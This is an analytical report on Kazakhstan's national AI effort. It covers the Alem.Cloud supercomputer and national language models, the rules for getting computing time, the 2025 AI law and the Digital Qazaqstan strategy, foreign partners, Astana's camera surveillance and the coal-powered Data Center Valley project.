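NITEC's *Sovereign computing infrastructure* lists three national language models. The largest, AlemLLM, has 247 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", a design in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 22 billion. The other two, KazLLM with 70 billion parameters and Sherkala with 8 billion, use the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.1.

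The design means AlemLLM takes much less computation to train and run than its size suggests. With 22 billion active parameters, the month of training described above would cover almost four trillion tokens. The whole model takes up about 494 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and the GPUs in one Alem.Cloud server have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. A single server could therefore run it, leaving the rest of the cluster for other work or more copies.

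It is unclear how much of AlemLLM's training ran on Alem.Cloud. The machine started in July 2025, and outside users had access to the model before the centre opened that October. Three months on the whole machine would in theory be enough to train it, but would leave little time for trial runs and testing. AlemLLM's developers may have trained it elsewhere or adapted an existing model. NITEC's description does not include this information, licence terms or scores on tests in Kazakh. The scores would matter most, because a national model is worth its cost only if it handles Kazakh better than the foreign models already available.

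There is better evidence that alem.gpt, the assistant at the centre's self-service counter, uses the supercomputer. According to GOV.KZ, it uses AI models running on Alem.Cloud's H200s, but the models are not named. AlemLLM and KazLLM are plausible candidates, since NIT describes both as models for government services. NIT has also built eGov.GPT, which won an award for the best government technology project at the AI & Digital Bridge forum in October 2026. An online jury chose the winner from an AI-compiled shortlist, so the award is weak evidence of how well the system works.

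Government services are likely to take up a growing share of the supercomputer's capacity. The ministry planned Alem.Cloud as the backbone of the National AI Platform, which lets agencies connect their own software to shared models. NIT is the platform's operator by law. In 2025 the ministry was already developing a tax helper, an "AI therapist" and a translator, among other services. Once the public depends on these, they have to run all day, and NIT cannot easily pause them to give a startup more chips.

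### Who gets computing time

When the chips arrived, the ministry promised that access would be "open to all", including startups and universities, but the actual rules are narrower. At the launch, the ministry told The Astana Times that the machine would carry out tasks "upon official requests from government bodies, research institutions, and other authorized organizations". Around December 2025, the ministry and NIT opened an online platform for applications, but only legal entities can use it. According to NITEC, these include government agencies, research and educational institutions, private companies, startups and residents of Astana Hub.

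An applicant chooses how many GPUs and processors and how much memory and storage it needs, sets a rental period and describes the project. A calculator estimates the cost, and the organisation signs the application digitally. Officials then allocate time under rules that favour strategically important projects. The priority fields range from public administration and healthcare to mining, farming, robotics and financial technology, so the list would exclude few serious applicants. How officials rank projects within those fields probably matters more, but NIT's announcement does not explain this.

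The announcement lists no prices, discounts or free quotas either. Price could matter more to startups than eligibility. Oleg Kruglyak, chief operating officer of the software company AgileSoft.kz, told The Astana Times in 2025 that large corporations would probably benefit first, and said he hoped smaller startups would get computing time as grants. The teams at Alem.ai have such small first sales that they might not be able to afford even a modest rental charge.

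The rule about legal entities affects the centre's users differently. QAIRU, the new AI university, can presumably apply as an educational institution. A student at Tomorrow School cannot apply alone and would need the school or the foundation behind it to apply. Participants in AI'preneurs start without a team or a company, so they can apply in their own name only after registering a company. Until then they depend on AlemPlus, the accelerator's own computing platform. Astana Hub has not said whose chips AlemPlus uses. If it runs on Alem.Cloud, the centre's startups have had a simple way to use the supercomputer all along.

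There are other possible sources of computing power. The science ministry is developing a network of academic supercomputers at four universities, with a total of 42 petaflops, according to The Astana Times. Kazakhtelecom's AI-Farabium is less likely to have spare capacity, since Mussin said in April 2026 that it was fully used.

Tokayev said in October 2026 that Kazakh companies and researchers were using both existing supercomputers, but he gave no figures. Neither the TOP500 entry nor NIT's announcements show how busy Alem.Cloud is, how many applications NIT has approved or how much time went to anyone at Alem.ai, so the machine could be idle or full of government work. The most useful figure would be the GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) that each group of users received. NIT should be able to calculate this, since applicants request GPUs for a fixed period.

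Alem.Cloud is large enough to meet the centre's needs. Most student projects, and most adaptations of existing models, fit on one server or a few of its GPUs. Giving each of the 16 startups in the fourth cohort a full server would take up about a quarter of the machine. If the centre's students and startups are not getting time on it, the likely reasons are the price, the access procedure or competition from government projects.

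## Partners, foreign suppliers and the national strategy

Kazakhstan's AI strategy has three main documents: a 2024 development concept, a 2025 law and a wider 2026 plan called Digital Qazaqstan. Only the concept gives Alem.ai a task. The flagship project of Digital Qazaqstan is Data Center Valley, a cluster of data centres in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz that will mainly sell computing power abroad.

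### The concept, the law and Digital Qazaqstan

The government approved its AI development concept for 2024–2029 on 24 July 2024. Two of its 40 measures concern the centre, according to the Japanese translation, *2024～2029年の人工知能（AI）開発コンセプト* (2024). The digital ministry and Astana Hub had to open an "Astana Center for AI" by the end of 2025, then attract participants, startups and researchers to it every year. The centre was also supposed to draw young people into the field and promote a national idea called "Generative Nation".

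The concept placed the centre in the Nur Alem sphere before President Tokayev announced the centre that September. Zhaslan Madiyev had already used the name while the concept was still a draft, when he told the government about an "Alem.AI National Center" in the sphere, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan's readiness to introduce AI into economic structures is assessed as high*. Tokayev seems to have backed a project the ministry had already planned.

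Madiyev's presentation is probably also the source of the centre's targets. Astana Hub later listed his figures for people, specialists, startups and research projects as aims for the centre, but he had presented them as yearly targets for a national programme to spread AI. His export target covered all IT exports. This may be why the aims look so far out of the centre's reach.

The AI law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), took effect on 18 January 2026, according to EY (2025). It divides AI systems into minimal, medium and high risk, depending on how much harm a failure could do. Owners classify their own systems and must manage the risks, review them at least once a year, keep documentation and tell users when a product or service relies on AI. Deepfakes and similar content need a visible warning and a machine-readable label.

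The law bans systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, exploit someone's age or disability, or use biometric data to infer race or political views in order to discriminate. It also bans scoring people by their social behaviour and detecting their emotions without consent, except where other laws allow it. The law does not mention Alem.ai, but it lets the AI ministry decide who gets priority on the national AI platform's computers.

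Kazakhstan's parliament adopted its AI law on 29 October 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*. South Korea had passed its own on 26 December 2024, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, so Al Jazeera's report in Grenada Chronicle was wrong to call Kazakhstan the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, to pass a law governing AI. Kazakhstan's law did take effect four days before South Korea's, which Hall Booth Smith's *South Korea Passes AI Law* dates to 22 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) makes the safer claim that it is the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia.

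Tokayev approved Digital Qazaqstan on 9 June 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital Economy*. The official summary, the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029*, includes these aims for 2029:

- an extra 1.5 percentage points of GDP a year, on average, from AI and digitalisation
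- at least twice the current IT exports
- at least three homegrown unicorns
- generative-AI literacy among at least 20% of the population
- smart-city standards for at least 70% of city residents

Kazakhstan's target for IT exports has already changed. The 2024 concept set a goal of $1.8 billion for 2029, more than three times the $547 million exported in 2023. The Digital Qazaqstan strategy calls for exports to at least double, while its action plan sets a lower target of at least 50% growth, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029*.

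Neither the summary nor the government's account of the action plan mentions a task for Alem.ai. The summary describes Data Center Valley as a sovereign "AI Hub" that will bring together computing power, research institutes and technology companies. The ministry had planned something similar for the sphere, but without the computing power.

### Partners in place and partners on paper

| Partner | Done so far | Still planned |
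|---|---|---|
| Network School | Members moved to a campus at the centre | Online university; a new town near Burabay |
| Ghent University | Announced a joint laboratory and its first two projects | Research grants and investment |
| Presight | Launched Astana's smart-city system at the centre | A laboratory, on an early list of tenants |
| Firebird | Signed a framework agreement with the AI ministry | Firebird Labs Kazakhstan |
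| NVIDIA | Supplied chips through a distributor; supported events | No announced laboratory or office at the centre |

Network School has gone furthest. It signed a memorandum with the AI ministry in July 2026 on moving its headquarters to Astana, and its members were at Alem.ai by October. According to GOV.KZ, more than 240 people from its team and the wider technology community had arrived in Kazakhstan, though they may not all work at the centre. Birbayeva said private investors would pay for the project. The ministry has presented Network School as a new unicorn based in Kazakhstan because it is raising money at a $2 billion valuation. It should not count towards the strategy's three homegrown unicorns, since Balaji Srinivasan founded it abroad.

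The Ghent laboratory has research topics, but its funding looks uncertain. The partners plan to seek investors and apply for grants from Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that ends in 2027. Firebird Labs is at an earlier stage. Euronews (2026) reported in June that the partners "plan to establish" it, and the ministry's account of Jensen Huang's October tour does not mention it.

NVIDIA has given the centre modest support. It was the general partner of AI Month, the series of events that ended with Huang's visit, and with OpenAI and Arizona State University it gave hackathon participants resources worth up to $1.5 million. Huang met students and startup founders at the centre on 23 October and held a public conversation with Madiyev. The ministry wrote that the visit "opens new opportunities" but reported no agreement.

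Several other partnerships are only memoranda. Officials signed one at the centre with the AI infrastructure company Aleria, covering Data Center Valley and a sovereign cloud, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Trilateral Memorandum of Understanding Signed to Advance Data Center Valley Project*. Another, with Citi and the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding, concerns a separate AI cluster for which Citi will "explore" financing, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Plans to Establish a World-Class Artificial Intelligence Cluster*.

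The most ambitious partnership is the Digital Silk Road, a proposed joint venture that would link data centres, satellites and a cable under the Caspian Sea. Madiyev hopes to build a business worth more than $100 billion on it. The October 2026 memorandum leaves the projects, sums and terms to later agreements, and its signatories have 100 days to agree on a plan.

### The government floor and Astana Smart City

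Astana Hub lists the eighth floor as reserved for the government's own use of AI, but it is unclear whether officials work there regularly. The ministry's account of Huang's tour covers the museum, the cinema and the self-service counter in detail, but not this floor.

Tokayev launched Astana Smart City at the centre in April 2026. Presight's software combines the city's data and systems in real time, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev Visits the Alem.ai Artificial Intelligence Center*. Alem.ai may only have hosted the launch, because the project's cameras feed a police operations centre. More than 22,000 cameras were already connected to it when The Astana Times published *Astana Advances Smart City Project to Strengthen Public Safety*. The city also planned more than 20,000 new cameras with over 35 kinds of video analysis, including facial and behavioural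 recognition, according to El.kz. The eventual plan is to connect more than 100,000 cameras, according to The Astana Times' *Astana Advances Smart City Initiative with AI-Powered Surveillance, Digital Twin Technology*.

Presight also took over Sergek, the city's existing camera network, with the city council's approval. City officials said the new project would fix the old network's shortcomings by giving the cameras a constant power supply and fibre-optic connections, according to Orda.kz's *UAE Company to Oversee Astana's Sergek Surveillance Network*.

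Before this project began, the political scientist Erica Marat (2020) argued that authorities across Eurasia were expanding surveillance "without public oversight", and that this was likely to help incumbents control urban populations. RFE/RL has reported concern about how the Kazakh government will use the data it collects. Critics cited by The Times of Central Asia object to the growth of a biometric database of children. Supporters say it helps keep strangers out of schools.

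Officials reply that the cameras make people safer. Madiyev has described the national video network, a related project, as a tool for monitoring public safety around the clock. The city says 91% of people surveyed in its Smart City app support centralised AI video surveillance, but the app's users are not a representative sample of residents. The Digital Qazaqstan action plan also includes connecting government systems to a service that lets citizens control how their personal data is used.

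Only the last of these addresses Marat's objection, which is about oversight rather than whether cameras prevent crime. The AI law does little more to address it. The law has no specific ban on live facial recognition in public places, and owners classify the risk of their own systems. It requires audits only from owners who want their systems officially listed as trusted. Regular audits by a body independent of the city and the police, with published results, would address the objection better.

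### Data Center Valley

Firebird, a US company that builds AI data centres, signed two agreements in Astana on 15 June 2026. The first, with the AI ministry, is a framework for cooperation that includes Firebird Labs. The second, with a Kazakhtelecom subsidiary, is a binding term sheet on the technical and organisational side of the data centres. *Data Center Valley*, by the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, announced a $10 billion package signed by the government, Firebird and NVIDIA. But neither agreement names NVIDIA as a signatory, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Says $10 Billion AI Data Center Project Is Moving Into Deployment* (2026).

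As far as the disclosed terms show, the $10 billion is not a binding commitment. The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* describes it as a potential total and NVIDIA as a supplier, not a financier. The first phase is to cost $5 billion, including $1 billion from Kazakhtelecom, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan and U.S. AI Companies Sign Agreements Worth $10 Billion* (2026) reported that the parties were still discussing how to spend the other $5 billion a week after the signing. In July the prime minister nevertheless told Tokayev that the project had attracted more than $10 billion of foreign investment.

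Madiyev says the cluster will have 100,000 GPUs, about 200 times as many as Alem.Cloud. Firebird aims to pass that number by the end of 2027, but the planned power supply makes this unlikely. The first phase of its project in Armenia has 18 megawatts for just over 6,000 GPUs, or about 3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would need about 300 megawatts. The plan in July was for one 125-megawatt centre in 2027, enough for about 42,000 GPUs, and another in 2028.

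*Kazakhstan Seeks Digital Leverage in AI Race* (Satubaldina, 2026) reports that construction has started on a smaller first facility of 50 megawatts, due to begin operating in June 2027. This facility, which could be the first part of the 125-megawatt centre, would have room for about 17,000 GPUs, more than 30 times as many as Alem.Cloud. Even a much smaller project would therefore greatly increase the country's computing capacity.

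The electricity will come mostly from coal. Kazakhtelecom's chair, Bagdat Mussin, described the project as turning "Ekibastuz coal into digital export revenue". The Times of Central Asia estimates that two 125-megawatt centres running around the clock would use 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.8% of the country's consumption in 2025. Kazakhstan imported nearly 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours from Russia that year to cover a shortage, which the two centres would more than double without new power stations. Coal power emits roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so running the centres on coal would emit about two million tonnes a year.

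Officials expect more than 250 permanent jobs at the site, so the benefits for Kazakhstan depend mainly on export revenue, which Madiyev puts at $3 billion a year or more, and on whether local researchers can use the machines. The ministry said in October that customers had reserved all 215 megawatts of the first phase. The disclosed terms set aside no capacity for Alem.ai or Kazakh universities.

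### How sovereign the system is

The decree on Digital Qazaqstan includes "technological sovereignty" among its goals, according to the Italian Trade Agency's *Kazakhstan adopts national strategy for large-scale digitalization, AI rollout* (2026). A useful way to test this goal is to examine the four layers that Alexandre Ferreira Gomes of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, described to Satubaldina: data, models, computing infrastructure and chips.

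Kazakhstan has the most control over its data. The government keeps its own data in a centre in Astana, and the AI law requires owners to process legally restricted data on local systems with no connection to public networks. Kazakhstan has less control over the capital's surveillance video. The Emirati company Presight supplies the software that analyses it, and the published accounts do not explain who can access the footage or what would happen to the system if Presight left. Much of the camera equipment is Chinese. bne IntelliNews' *Is Kazakhstan building a digital utopia, or a China-style surveillance state?* cites a report that Sergek was built with the Chinese manufacturer Dahua as technical partner.

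The models are partly sovereign. KazLLM and Sherkala use the architecture of Meta's Llama, but the state can keep running a model it has already downloaded even if Meta changes its policy. The state would still depend on foreign developers for better designs.

The state owns and runs Alem.Cloud, so it controls that computer. At Data Center Valley, Kazakhtelecom will provide the power, cooling and telecoms, while Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary finances the AI hardware. Those machines will be in Kazakhstan and subject to its laws, but if Firebird owns them and foreign customers have booked them, the government cannot simply use them for its own work.

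Kazakhstan depends on foreign suppliers for chips. Its two fastest supercomputers use NVIDIA chips, whose export the US government controls. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to a group of countries that includes Kazakhstan. US policy has changed several times since, and the Kazakh government's announcement of the Firebird agreements does not mention a licence. If the US refused one, existing chips would keep working, but Kazakhstan could not easily add more or replace them.

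Huang argued for national control of data. *NVIDIA CEO Sees Kazakhstan as Emerging AI Hub During First Visit* (Satubaldina, 2026) quotes him as saying, "That data belongs to you, just as your natural resources belong to you." Asked whether Kazakhstan should invest in its own language models, he called it a national security concern. He has a commercial interest in this answer, because every country that trains its own models needs chips. His argument is still reasonable for Kazakh-language services and sensitive state data, but it leaves out that a country following his advice would reduce its dependence on foreign AI services by relying more on NVIDIA's chips.

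Kazakhstan's foreign policy reduces this risk somewhat by keeping both Washington and Beijing as partners. *Economist: Kazakhstan Bets on AI-Driven Governance* (Omirgazy, 2026), a summary of an article in The Economist, reports that the country takes part in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, and in the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO.

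Belonging to both gives Kazakhstan access to American chips and to Chinese robots, which researchers in Astana are adapting for pipelines and mines. But the United States has restricted exports to Dahua and Hikvision, another supplier of Kazakhstan's cameras, since 2019, and its chip controls are partly meant to keep advanced chips out of China. If US officials became worried that Chinese companies could gain access to the GPUs in Ekibastuz, they could delay the licences the whole project depends on.
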